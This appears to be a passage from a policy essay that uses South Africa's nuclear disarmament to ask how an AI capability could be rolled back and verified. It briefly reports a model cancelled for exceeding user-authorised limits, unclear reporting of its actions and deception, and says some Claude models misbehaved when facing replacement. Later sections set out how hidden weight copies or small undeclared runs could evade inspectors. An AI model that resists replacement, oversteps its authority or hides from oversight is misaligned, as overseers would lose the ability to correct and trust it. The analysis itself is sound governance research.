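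The project is still at an early stage. In July 2026 the energy ministry allowed Quantum Leap to acquire and use uranium and nuclear equipment at Pelindaba. TimesLIVE's *ASP Isotopes’ subsidiary evaluates pilot metal-conversion facility in Namibia* (2026) notes that the company had no approval to test uranium enrichment outside its agreement with Necsa. Nuclear Engineering International describes the test facility at Pelindaba as already built, but in October workers were still refurbishing an earlier facility's building. The chief executive said the company was a step closer to enrichment, so presumably it had not started enriching uranium.

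HALEU is not bomb material, and making it under safeguards is legal. But it is closer to bomb material than its enrichment level makes it seem. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of U-238 for every atom of U-235. At 20% enrichment only four are left, so the plant has already removed most of the U-238 that must be removed to reach weapon grade. A state with a stock of HALEU and a plant it could reconfigure would need only a fraction of the enrichment work that the Y-Plant did. Inspectors would be in the building, which they never were while the Y-Plant was running, and they would have a good chance of noticing the reconfiguration.

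### How long a new bomb would take

Reconstitution time is how long a state would need to have a working weapon again after deciding to rebuild. The IAEA publishes figures for one part of this, conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn nuclear material it already has into the metal parts of a weapon.

| Form of uranium | IAEA conversion time | South Africa's stock at the end of 2014 |
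|---|---|---|
| HEU metal | 7–10 days | Probably most of the 220–250 kg of fresh 80–90% HEU |
| HEU oxide and other pure compounds | 1–3 weeks | Possibly some of the other fresh HEU |
| HEU in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | About 210 kg in spent fuel |
| Uranium below 20% U-235 | 3–12 months | Imported reactor fuel |

These figures apply only to a state that has already built and tested its workshops and made all the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. South Africa met those conditions in 1989 but does not in 2026, so the table does not mean that the country is ten days from a bomb.

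A fuller estimate has to cover the other ingredients too. A government could work on the material and on the weapon at the same time, so the slower of the two sets the pace:

reconstitution time = (longer of time to get HEU and time to prepare the weapon) + conversion time

In the next table, S marks a sourced entry and J marks a judgement. The durations are for a crude gun-type device like the one the AEC finished in 1979, and all except the conversion times are judgements.

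| | November 1989 | Late 1993 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 385 kg in seven cores (S) | The same HEU as metal, under safeguards (S); days to convert (S) | 220–250 kg of fresh 80–90% HEU (S, for 2014); days to convert if metal (S) |
| Enrichment plant | Y-Plant running (S) | Y-Plant closed and its high-enrichment stages gone (S); 4–6 years to replace (J) | None running, HALEU plant planned (S); 5–8 years to build one and make enough HEU (J) |
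| Weapons workshops | Circle working, Advena laboratories nearly finished (S) | Cleared, tools passing to industry (S); 3–9 months (J) | Suitable tools in ordinary factories (J); 6–18 months (J) |
| Documents | Full manufacturing records (S) | Most classified papers shredded, some studies left (S); 3–9 months to redo the work (J) | Survival of the remaining studies unknown (J); 1–2 years (J) |
| Experienced people | About 150 in weapons work (S) | Laid off or transferred, but mostly still of working age (S); 1–6 months to reassemble a team (J) | A designer aged 40 in 1989 is now 77 (arithmetic); 1–3 years to train a new team (J) |
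| Political will | Government had just chosen to disarm (S) | Government wanted the world to believe it (J) | Bound by treaties and its own law (S); no sign of wanting a bomb (J) |

South Africa's own history helps in estimating how long rebuilding would take. The AEC completed a device, without its core, about three years after the prime minister's approval in 1974. Armscor finished a deliverable prototype the year after the Circle opened. A new team would have better computers and machine tools and would know that it can be done, so three years seems a reasonable upper limit for a crude device. The Y-Plant, which enriched the uranium, produced enough HEU for one bomb about eight years after construction began in 1971. A second attempt at enrichment might go faster, but few of the people who understood the first plant can still be working.

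The estimates for people, documents and workshops overlap, because a new team would redo the design while it equipped a workshop. They should not be added up. That leaves these totals for a crude device:

| | Late 1993 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With the retained HEU | 6–12 months (J) | 1–3 years (J) |
| Without any HEU | 4–6 years (J) | 5–8 years (J) |

The passage of time since 1993 has added perhaps a year or two to the rebuilding time in either case. Removing the HEU would add about four or five years. Nearly everything South Africa destroyed, including the drawings, the weapon parts and the workshops, affects the time needed to prepare a weapon. That preparation time determines the total only because South Africa still has the HEU. In a country without HEU, engineers could redo all the drawings while they waited for the enrichment plant.

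A government that had decided to break its treaties would probably feel more urgency than Armscor did and accept a worse bomb than Armscor's first qualified model. If it instead wanted a better weapon than the 1979 device, and took the eight years that Armscor needed for that model, giving up the HEU would hardly delay the programme.

The planned HALEU plant is the bigger problem for these estimates. If it works, rebuilding without the old HEU could take perhaps 1–3 years instead of 5–8, and shipping that stock to America would then delay rebuilding by much less. That would be a reason to decide what to do with the HEU before the plant opens.

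Recruiting new nuclear staff does little to change how long rebuilding would take. In June 2026 Necsa and the University of Pretoria agreed to train a new generation of nuclear scientists and engineers (Campbell, 2026, *Necsa and Pretoria University have signed an MoU to collaborate*). These trainees could learn weapons work faster than people with no nuclear training, but none of them will have done it, and any country with a research reactor needs such staff.

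### How much warning there would be

Reconstitution time is counted from the decision to rebuild, but outsiders can respond only once they notice the effort. With the retained HEU, that could take a long time. A government could secretly train its team and build the non-nuclear parts with ordinary machine tools, leaving the uranium untouched until the end. Until then, the IAEA's cameras would show nothing unusual. The agency would probably know within hours if the vault were opened, but by then the preparations assumed in the 7–10 day estimate would be complete. A project of one to three years might therefore give other countries about two weeks' warning.

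Without the HEU, the same government would have to build an enrichment plant and run it long enough to make tens of kilograms, which would be hard to hide. South Africa's record supports this, since outsiders knew it could make HEU long before they knew whether it had finished any bombs. Removing the uranium would add years to any rebuilding, but the strongest argument for removing it is that outsiders would have warning of the attempt.

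A middle-income country could afford the roughly 200 million dollars that the original programme cost, but the political damage to a government caught making a bomb would be much greater. NTI lists the commitments South Africa would break, including the 1996 Treaty of Pelindaba, which made Africa a nuclear-weapon-free zone, and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which South Africa ratified in 2019. A 1993 law also forbids the country to develop such weapons.

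South Africa would also lose fuel if it broke its promise not to build nuclear weapons. The uranium for SAFARI-1 comes from the United States, and French and American suppliers provide fuel components for Koeberg. In March 2024 Mantashe called on the United States to let South Africa turn its own uranium into nuclear fuel, according to the Mail & Guardian's *We want our own nuclear energy now, says Mantashe* (2024). This is understandable after the American cut-offs of the 1970s. But a domestic enrichment industry would reduce the time needed to build a bomb, and it would also reduce the political consequences because South Africa would depend less on foreign suppliers.

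Irreversibility is therefore a matter of degree. The political consequences of rebuilding make South Africa's disarmament fairly hard to reverse, and the time required makes it moderately so. But other countries would get surprisingly little warning, almost entirely because South Africa kept a few hundred kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

### Iran, where others did the dismantling

South Africa chose to disarm, whereas Israel and the United States tried to remove Iran's capability by force. In June 2025 they bombed the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and the uranium-processing site at Isfahan. Israel also killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists, a brutal attempt to eliminate tacit knowledge. Both countries attacked Iran again in 2026.

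The IAEA estimated that just before the strikes Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten weapons if enriched further. Inspectors had been checking this stock regularly. After the strikes Iran suspended cooperation, and in the autumn of 2025 the IAEA reported that it had lost "continuity of knowledge", meaning it could no longer confirm the quantity or location of material it had previously verified.

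An early American intelligence assessment, leaked to the press, put the delay at a few months, and the Pentagon soon afterwards said one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought Iran could be enriching again within months and said nobody could undo its knowledge. Iran's foreign minister likewise argued that bombs could not destroy the science of enrichment. Both had motives for saying this, since Grossi wanted his inspectors back and the minister wanted the strikes to look futile. But they were probably right, because Iran had spent decades building centrifuges and thousands of people must have worked on them.

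The bombing damaged Iran's enrichment capacity, the slowest ingredient to replace. South Africa shut its Y-Plant on de Klerk's order alone, and its engineers later explained to inspectors how the plant had worked. In Iran, the attackers had to guess what was left under the rubble. By the end of 2025, the IAEA knew less about Iran's uranium than it had before the bombing, whereas in South Africa it had monitored the vault with cameras.

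The effect on political will may matter even more in the long run. South Africa's government had concluded that the bomb was a liability. A government whose enemies have bombed it while it had no nuclear weapon could easily conclude the opposite, and it would then need only money and time to acquire everything else in the table.

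## What rolling back an AI capability would have to remove

How fast South Africa could build another bomb depends mainly on the uranium it kept. Anyone who wants to roll back an AI capability needs to know whether AI has a similar ingredient that takes years to replace and that someone could remove.

One AI capability that governments might want to roll back is breaking into well-defended computers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which the company began releasing in September 2026, scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of finding weaknesses in software, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra* (2026). If governments decided that nobody should have such a system, they would have to switch off GPT-6 Astra and also prevent anyone from training another one, which would be harder.

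### Matching the ingredients

An AI model of this kind consists of weights, the numbers that training produces. During training, specialised chips run huge amounts of data through the model while a program repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's answers. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights can run the model.

The ingredients of a nuclear programme have rough counterparts in AI:

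| Nuclear programme | AI | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Highly enriched uranium | Computing hardware | The same chips do ordinary civilian work, and people can rent them from abroad |
| Finished devices | Model weights | Anyone with access can make perfect copies that leave no trace on the original |
| Documents | Code, training methods and data | Developers have already published much of it |
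| Weapons staff | Researchers and engineers | They work in many countries and companies, and AI systems now do some of their work |

Hardware is the closest match to what South Africa dismantled. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*. A data centre of that size is expensive and uses a lot of power, so it would be at least as hard to hide as the Y-Plant.

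South Africa could ship all its highly enriched uranium abroad with little disruption, but no country could do the same with its data centres. Chips also have no equivalent of an enrichment level above which they are mainly useful for something dangerous. A gun-type bomb needs about as much uranium today as it did in 1979, whereas the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls every year.

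An AI model's weights are ready to use, like a bomb, and easy to copy, like a drawing. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a cheap portable drive. When Armscor took a device apart, there was one fewer device, and inspectors could weigh the uranium that came out. Inspectors who confirm that a file has been deleted can't tell from the deletion how many other copies exist. Running the weights takes chips, but far fewer than training them did.

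Some developers also release open-weight models, which anyone can download. Nobody can recall those.

### What companies do with models they withdraw

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the model had not met safety standards. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it gave up less easily on hard tasks than before. But according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, it did not reliably stay within the limits users had authorised or tell them clearly what it had done. Internal tests also found more deceptive behaviour than in the earlier model.

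When people talk about AI companies pulling back, they sometimes mean decisions like OpenAI's to cancel a release. There is no sign that OpenAI deleted the weights. Deletion would be surprising, since Jain's complaints concern behaviour that more training might correct, and the underlying model was expensive to make. De Klerk's government would have done something similar if it had locked the six devices in their vault and promised not to use them.

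In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of every model it uses heavily in-house from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It wants to avoid "irreversibly closing any doors". Its reasons include that some users prefer older models and that researchers can still learn from them. In tests, some Claude models also misbehaved when they faced replacement and had no other way to object. Anthropic adds, more speculatively, that the models might have interests that matter morally.

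Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, the first model to go through its full retirement process. The company normally ends public access to a retired model but keeps the weights. Paying customers can still use Opus 3, however, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*. Anthropic hopes to make other past models public again at some point.

Keeping the weights of a model like Opus 3, which newer systems have long overtaken, seems harmless and probably good. It also preserves evidence. Anyone who later wants to know what the model could do can test it, whereas Kelley arrived in South Africa after the engineers had taken the bombs apart. But the published commitment makes no exception for a model that turns out to be dangerous. Anthropic should add an exception before one is needed, because a company that keeps the weights can restore the capability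 as soon as it has chips available to run them.

### Taking knowledge out of a model

Deleting a whole model to remove one dangerous skill also removes useful ones, such as translating letters and fixing spreadsheets, so researchers have looked for ways to remove only the knowledge of a single subject.

One approach, called unlearning, trains a finished model further so that it fails on questions about a chosen subject while still answering others. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) found that the methods they tested mostly left the knowledge in place, and they could restore most of the model's lost accuracy. Other researchers have had similar results. A model that no longer answers a question may be more like the Kalahari shaft in 1992, when it was covered by a shed, than in 1993, when it was full of concrete.

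The other approach is to leave the subject out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered out material relevant to biological weapons and trained models from scratch on the remaining data. These models resisted attempts to restore the knowledge far better than models that had learned it and then supposedly unlearned it, and they did no worse on unrelated subjects. However, they could still use the missing information when a question included it. They were also small, at about seven billion weights each.

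Filtering training data looks like the better method, but it suits facts more than skills. A developer can leave out papers about a particular virus. It is much harder to leave out what makes a model good at breaking into computers, because most of that is an understanding of how software works, which customers also pay for. Filtering also does not change models that already exist. If a developer later trains a filtered model on text written by an unfiltered one, some of the missing knowledge could come back.

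### How fast retraining gets cheaper

If every copy of a model were somehow gone, somebody would have to train it again. The difficulty depends on how much computing this takes, which researchers measure in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations chips perform. Better methods and data reduce the number needed to reach a given level of capability.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly. They combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale, and then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F like this:

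C = k × log F + b

Here k is how much capability rises with extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb ÷ k). They estimated k at 0.168 and the yearly rise in b at 0.297, so the compute needed falls by a factor of exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, each year.

That figure is uncertain. To estimate k, they needed families of models trained the same way at different sizes, and they had enough data on only three, all from Meta's Llama series, with four models in each. Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold yearly fall, and Llama 3.1 alone gives a twentyfold one. With statistical uncertainty included, the range runs from 1 to 50, where 1 would mean no progress.

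*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies risks from advanced AI, reports higher numbers using a simpler method. It takes a capability level, finds the least compute any model has used to reach it so far, and measures how fast that minimum falls. The median across levels was sixteenfold a year, and a weighted average was about sixtyfold. Taking other studies into account, the author's best guess is twentyfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 200-fold. The previous standard estimate was threefold, but it used data only up to 2023 and left out post-training, the later stages of training that have produced many recent gains.

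MIRI's study measures catch-up, meaning how fast others can cheaply reach a level that somebody has already reached. This is more relevant to a rollback than how fast better methods improve the best models, because anyone trying to restore a deleted capability would be aiming at a known target.

But the individual results range from about twofold a year at one level to about 30,000-fold at another. In the comments under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one critic called the method unreliable and blamed two models that had used unusually large amounts of compute. The author reran the analysis without them, and the weighted average fell to 44 while the median stayed at 16. The critic conceded the point about the two models but still preferred the median, which is the better summary of data this scattered. Asked for a forecast, the same critic expected the compute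 needed to match one recent model to fall about thirteenfold in a year, so their disagreement was mainly about the method.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an informal review by a researcher at a group that tracks AI trends, estimates an annual fall of about tenfold, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. Its author calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" but thinks it adds up to a fall of several times a year, which seems about right. For planning, threefold is a reasonable cautious figure and sixteenfold a reasonable alarming one.

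### What a deleted model would cost to retrain

If the compute needed for a given model falls by a factor of r each year, a model that first took F operations will take F ÷ rⁿ after n years. After two years, it will take 1/9 of the original compute at the slower rate (r = 3) and 1/256 at the faster rate (r = 16).

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model released in September 2025, took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Suppose that one chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for two dollars an hour. (Both are round figures chosen for illustration.) The original run would then take about 2.6 million chip-hours. If every copy vanished and somebody retrained a model of equal ability two years later, the bill would be:

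| Yearly fall in compute | Operations needed | Time on 1,000 chips | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 110 days | $5.3 million |
| Threefold | 4.2 × 10²³ | 12 days | $590,000 |
| Sixfold | 1.1 × 10²³ | 3 days | $150,000 |
| Sixteenfold | 1.5 × 10²² | 10 hours | $21,000 |

A small company could afford it at the slow rate, and many individuals could at the fast rate. A larger model would cost more to begin with. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, about 17 times as many. On the same assumptions, that would cost about $92 million at first and, after two years, $10 million at the slow rate or $360,000 at the fast rate. None of these figures includes salaries, data or failed experiments, which can easily cost more than the final run.

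The passing of time slightly favoured disarmament in South Africa, but in AI it works strongly against rolling back a capability. A limit on the size of training runs that was tight enough when governments adopted it could be far too loose two years later.

### Whether the price would keep falling

The compute needed to reach a given AI capability falls because thousands of people look for better methods and test them on ever more hardware. If a rollback applied to only one company or country, everyone else would continue this research and the compute needed would keep falling. It would fall much more slowly if the rollback stopped most of the research everywhere, so applying last year's rate to the years after such a ban would exaggerate how fast the capability could return.

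Developers can also use distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's abilities and needed only about 3% of the compute. MIRI deliberately counts such gains because existing models will normally be available to train new ones, but after a thorough rollback they wouldn't be. Ho and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models, so their sixfold estimate is a better guide to that situation, though developers often don't disclose whether they used distillation.

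Removing hardware might slow the research too. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review by a team at the University of Chicago, which found that the biggest advances in methods took large amounts of compute to develop and test. Some also save proportionally more compute in larger runs. In one comparison, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed about 6 times less compute than an older design in very small runs, and 26 times less in runs 30 times bigger. The study extrapolated those savings to runs more than 100,000 times larger than any it had carried out, so its overall figures deserve caution. But if the pattern holds, people confined to small clusters would both train weaker models and find fewer improvements.

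A group rebuilding a deleted AI model would still have every improvement already published. Chip limits could keep people from discovering new methods, but the group would mostly want the existing ones.

### Four months behind

Open-weight developers regularly reach capabilities that closed models had first, which gives more direct evidence of how quickly others can catch up. In May 2026 Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's capability index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

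Individual models show the same thing. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and scores 150 on the index. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 148 the following January with about a tenth of GPT-5's estimated compute. Its successor, Kimi K2.6, reached 152 in April. So if OpenAI had deleted GPT-5 on the day of its release, anyone with enough chips could have run a model about as good within eight months.

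The real gap between open and closed models may be wider than the average, because developers can tune their models to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison of public and private tests, suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost half. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also reports a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of furniture assembly. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an open model took more than a year to match GPT-4, but a strong open counterpart to OpenAI's first reasoning model took only four months, though it did not fully catch up.

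Even if the true figure is eight months, a leading company that acts alone in withdrawing a model gives the world very little extra time. Withdrawing the model may still be worthwhile, because a few months may be enough to repair vulnerable software, but such a short delay is a strong reason not to call the withdrawal a rollback.

The lag would probably grow if all the leading companies stopped together, because followers would have to do more of the exploring themselves. Followers now know from the leaders' models what is possible, just as Soviet physicists knew after 1945 that a bomb would work. They may also train their own models on the leaders' models' answers, which is called distillation. But followers would keep everything they had already released, so a rollback that began today could at best return the world to the level of the open models that people have already downloaded.

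### Whether skill is still scarce

Building AI takes tacit knowledge too. When GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that AI is "grown, more than designed" and described an experimental process that often surprises the people running it, according to Tom's Hardware. American weapons designers talked about judgement in quite a similar way.

The compute estimates offer weak evidence that such skill matters. In February 2025 xAI's Grok 3 became the first model in MIRI's data to reach a certain score. About a week later Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with, by the estimates, roughly a tenth of the compute. Nobody makes even a year's worth of progress in a week, so unless the estimates are badly wrong, Anthropic must have already known how to do something that xAI did not. Outsiders can't tell whether that was tacit skill or well-kept secrets.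 The difference matters for a rollback because other developers could use a secret as soon as it leaked, but they would still have to learn a skill.

But AI systems are taking over some of the work through which people acquire the skill. According to InfoCity, OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is its first model trained with substantial help from earlier models. OpenAI has an interest in making its models sound useful, and its claim doesn't specify how much of the difficult judgement still came from people. But if the claim is even partly true, some of the know-how for building AI is now stored in model weights. MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument that a technology can be uninvented depends on skill being held by people, who retire and die. Know-how stored in weights isn't lost that way, and a company can run a thousand copies of a model at once.

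However, a model that writes good code cannot necessarily manage a training run across 100,000 chips. Only a few companies have done this, and they mostly keep their methods private. Losing the teams that ran this training could set a new programme back considerably. It would matter much less for retraining an older model, which by then would need far fewer chips and could follow published methods.

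The need for tacit knowledge probably still makes the most advanced AI capabilities hard to rebuild for a while, but it hardly slows the rebuilding of older ones. This obstacle also depends on removing the AI systems that do the engineering. If a government deleted every model able to break into computers but left the best programming assistants running, those assistants could do the engineering needed to rebuild the deleted models. Removing the assistants too would be far harder to justify to the public, because nearly everyone who uses them is doing ordinary work.

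## How an AI rollback could be verified

Governments that agreed to remove an AI capability would each want proof that the others had done so. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI, argues that if some AI systems could automate AI research, countries might have to delete them and go back to weaker ones, and that verifying this "appears difficult". Most other proposals address the easier task of detecting large new training runs. Many of the tools they describe would also help to verify a rollback, but not the hardest part of it.

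### Following the chips

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) found that the strongest systems for verifying nuclear agreements had no known major failures, although weaker earlier ones had repeatedly missed undeclared sites. Baker concluded that the foreseeable problems with verifying AI agreements would be manageable if governments prepared, mainly by developing ways to inspect AI chips without exposing the secrets on them.

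Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed such a scheme. Software on each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights in the chip's memory. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and checkpoints (intermediate copies of the weights). Governments track chips from the factory so that nobody can stockpile them secretly. Inspectors then pick chips at random, match their snapshots to a transcript, and check that repeating the recorded training would produce those weights.

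Inspectors can keep the work manageable by checking a random sample of chips. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and used 1,000 of them for a forbidden run. If an inspector picks n chips at random, the chance of missing all 1,000 is about 0.99ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is 300. But the sample can only include chips that inspectors know about.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, adapted a framework that the IAEA uses. Like the inspectors in South Africa, they ask whether a declaration is correct and complete, which they split into four questions:

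- Did the declared computing work happen as declared?
- Did it follow the rules?
- Did the declared data centres do any other work?
- Are there hidden data centres?

They describe six largely independent ways to answer these questions. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The others rely on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies. A cheat will exploit whichever of the four questions inspectors are worst at answering, so being good at the other three doesn't help much.

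Inspectors can use compute accounting to show that a data centre did no undeclared work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) explains how a developer accounts for every job it ran and shows that the operations add up to everything the chips could have done. The IAEA reasoned in the same way when it used the Y-Plant's running time to estimate how much HEU the plant could have made.

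Like the uranium balance, this method is limited by its margin of error. A data centre with 10,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, performs about 10²⁵ operations a month. If the sensors leave 5% of that uncertain (an invented figure), the developer could hide 5 × 10²³ operations. That is more than anyone would need to retrain DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp two years after its release, even if the compute required fell only threefold a year. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to work that occupies thousands of chips for months. They accept that external sensors suit cases where a small undeclared share isn't a major concern, but in a rollback that share could be enough to restore the capability.

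### A draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) turned many of these ideas into a draft treaty led by the United States and China. Within 120 days, each country would register the locations and serial numbers of every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. It would update the register every 90 days. Inspectors would work on site with cameras and power meters, and could rerun declared jobs to see whether the results matched. If they couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

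The draft also covers people, which the IAEA team's objectives in South Africa did not. Officials would interview researchers, track where they work, and place American and Chinese auditors inside high-risk organisations, including former AI companies. Staff who reported violations could get asylum, and confidentiality agreements could not prevent them from reporting. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical. Buys found contact details for 272 former South African bomb-makers, so a treaty organisation could probably keep track of 5,000 people, though this would intrude heavily on researchers who had done nothing wrong.

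All this amounts to a freeze, since the draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations but lets people keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 that had already passed that limit by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using weights that are already public, so they would ban only large amounts of further training on such models. A rollback would also have to stop people from running certain models, and Scher and colleagues consider the use of existing models much harder to police than the creation of new ones.

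### An honest register can hide a purpose

South Africa's uranium inventory was accurate even though officials were passing off a test shaft as a workshop. A register of AI chips could likewise be accurate but reveal little about what the chips were used for. Shavit points out that training a model to benefit society takes the same hardware as training one for crime, and that the two differ at most in the code and data. An agreement therefore needs inspectors who can examine the work done on the chips.

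Under the draft treaty, developers would have to show their code and data for any new training run above 10²² operations, and inspectors from both countries would have to approve the run in writing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that inspectors could search training data for forbidden material, but warns that a developer might disguise a job as a permitted one. Purpose is harder to check once a model exists, because a model that finds flaws in software will do so for a defender or an attacker. Inspectors would have to read what users had asked it, and most users would reasonably object.

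### Keeping records before anyone asks

The best evidence that South Africa's declaration was complete came from fifteen years of operating logs that the AEC happened to have kept. Governments can't count on AI developers to do the same, so they should require developers to keep training records for many years, starting before there is any agreement to verify. The proposals mostly cover shorter histories. Shavit's inspections cover the past few months, and the draft treaty's reporting rules apply to training runs that have not yet begun. To protect privacy, Baker and colleagues suggest storing some sensitive data for perhaps only days, which is sensible for users' prompts but much less so for training logs. Cost is not a good reason to discard records either, since they estimate that storing usage data would add about 0.01% to the cost of running a large model.

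Unlike the AEC in the early 1980s, AI developers who expect an inspection will know what their logs ought to show. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) offers a partial remedy for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a customer's needs. During the run, the system sends the customer hashes of the intermediate results. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the code, so the developer can't secretly rewrite the records later. The customer can then check any stretch of the run. A treaty organisation could collect hashes in the same way, but it couldn't use the hashes from one run to detect another that the developer never mentioned.

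### Inspect first, delete afterwards

Kelley's first lesson from South Africa was that nobody should destroy evidence before it has been analysed. Scher and colleagues apply this lesson to AI chips. Their treaty would forbid destroying chips without oversight, and would count even broken chips as working until the treaty organisation had certified their destruction. South Africa had no similar rules for its weapon parts.

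Models need a similar rule, but keeping the evidence can mean keeping the capability. The transcript used to prove how a model was trained includes checkpoints, and the last checkpoints are practically the model itself. Inspectors who keep them preserve the capability, but if the developer deletes them before inspectors arrive, nobody can confirm what it deleted. The best order is probably for inspectors to test the model, rerun parts of its training, and then watch the developer delete the weights and every checkpoint. They could keep the hashes, logs and test results, since nobody can run a model from those. The hashes would identify an exact copy that turned up later, but they wouldn't match a copy with even one weight changed.

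### Access that a suspect can refuse

Inspectors in South Africa had hardly any legal powers and learned a great deal because the government wanted them to. The draft treaty gives inspectors stronger formal rights. A country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But every member of an executive council must consent to each inspection. The council's first members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own data centres. The inspected country also helps choose the inspectors. Both governments would keep gathering intelligence on each other, and a veto would look suspicious. Still, the IAEA has hardly ever used its power to demand special inspections, and a rule that lets the inspected country refuse is unlikely to work better.

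South Africa wanted to be believed in 1993, and no treaty can make a government want that. A treaty can reward openness, and the draft does so by letting countries that accept inspectors keep using their chips. Whistleblowers can also partly make up for a government's lack of goodwill. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees read their employer's declarations in private and meet inspectors regularly, so that anyone who knows a declaration is false has a safe chance to report it. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and many of them would have to keep quiet if a declaration about their work were false. But a government could do what South Africa did and let very few people see the whole programme, which will get easier as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

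### A company deletes a model

Suppose a company promises to delete a model that can break into well-defended computers. It trained the model with 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations on 10,000 chips, which would have taken about 11 days at the speed assumed above. Inspectors arrive before the deletion, and the company cooperates fully.

| What the company claims | How inspectors could check | What they would learn |
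|---|---|---|
| This training run produced the model | Rerun parts of it from stored checkpoints | Strong evidence, if the company kept its records |
| The run used these machines for 11 days | Compare chip logs, power readings and the register | Strong evidence for the main run, but a small extra run could hide in the margin of error |
| We have erased every copy on this list | Watch staff wipe or shred each drive | Near certainty about the listed drives |
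| We no longer run the model | Monitor the declared data centres | Good evidence about large-scale use there |
| No other copy exists | Interview staff and examine records of outgoing traffic | They might find a copy but could never rule one out |

Whether the capability is gone depends on the last claim. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, calls the verifiable deletion of weights "an unsolved problem". Developers train on many machines and save many checkpoints, so even an honest company could overlook a copy. A terabyte of weights, about the size of the top open models, can cross a ten-gigabit network link in about 13 minutes. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording fingerprints of all traffic between a data centre and the outside world. This could expose a large unexplained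 transfer if the recording began before the model was finished, but it would not detect an employee carrying the weights out on a portable drive.

The Y-Plant could make only a limited amount of HEU, but copying a model takes almost no computing, so inspectors can't put a similar limit on the number of copies. Mathematical proofs don't solve this problem either. With the method in *ZK-APEX* (2025), a device's owner can prove that they correctly applied an unlearning procedure to a model, without revealing its weights. But the proof covers only the new version, and the old one may still be on the device. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests checking promises of unlearning by rerunning some of a developer's work, but it rates current unlearning techniques as insufficient.

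A hidden copy would still need chips to run on. *The Closing Window* therefore recommends that once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, governments should at least monitor how its developer runs models and watch for leaks of the weights. Such monitoring could catch large-scale use, but running a model for a few people takes much less hardware than offering it to millions. The 16 H100 chips that the draft treaty would leave unregistered have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, enough to hold a terabyte of weights. Scher and colleagues set the limit there partly because a forbidden training run on so few chips would take about two years, but the limit would not stop someone from running a copy they already have.

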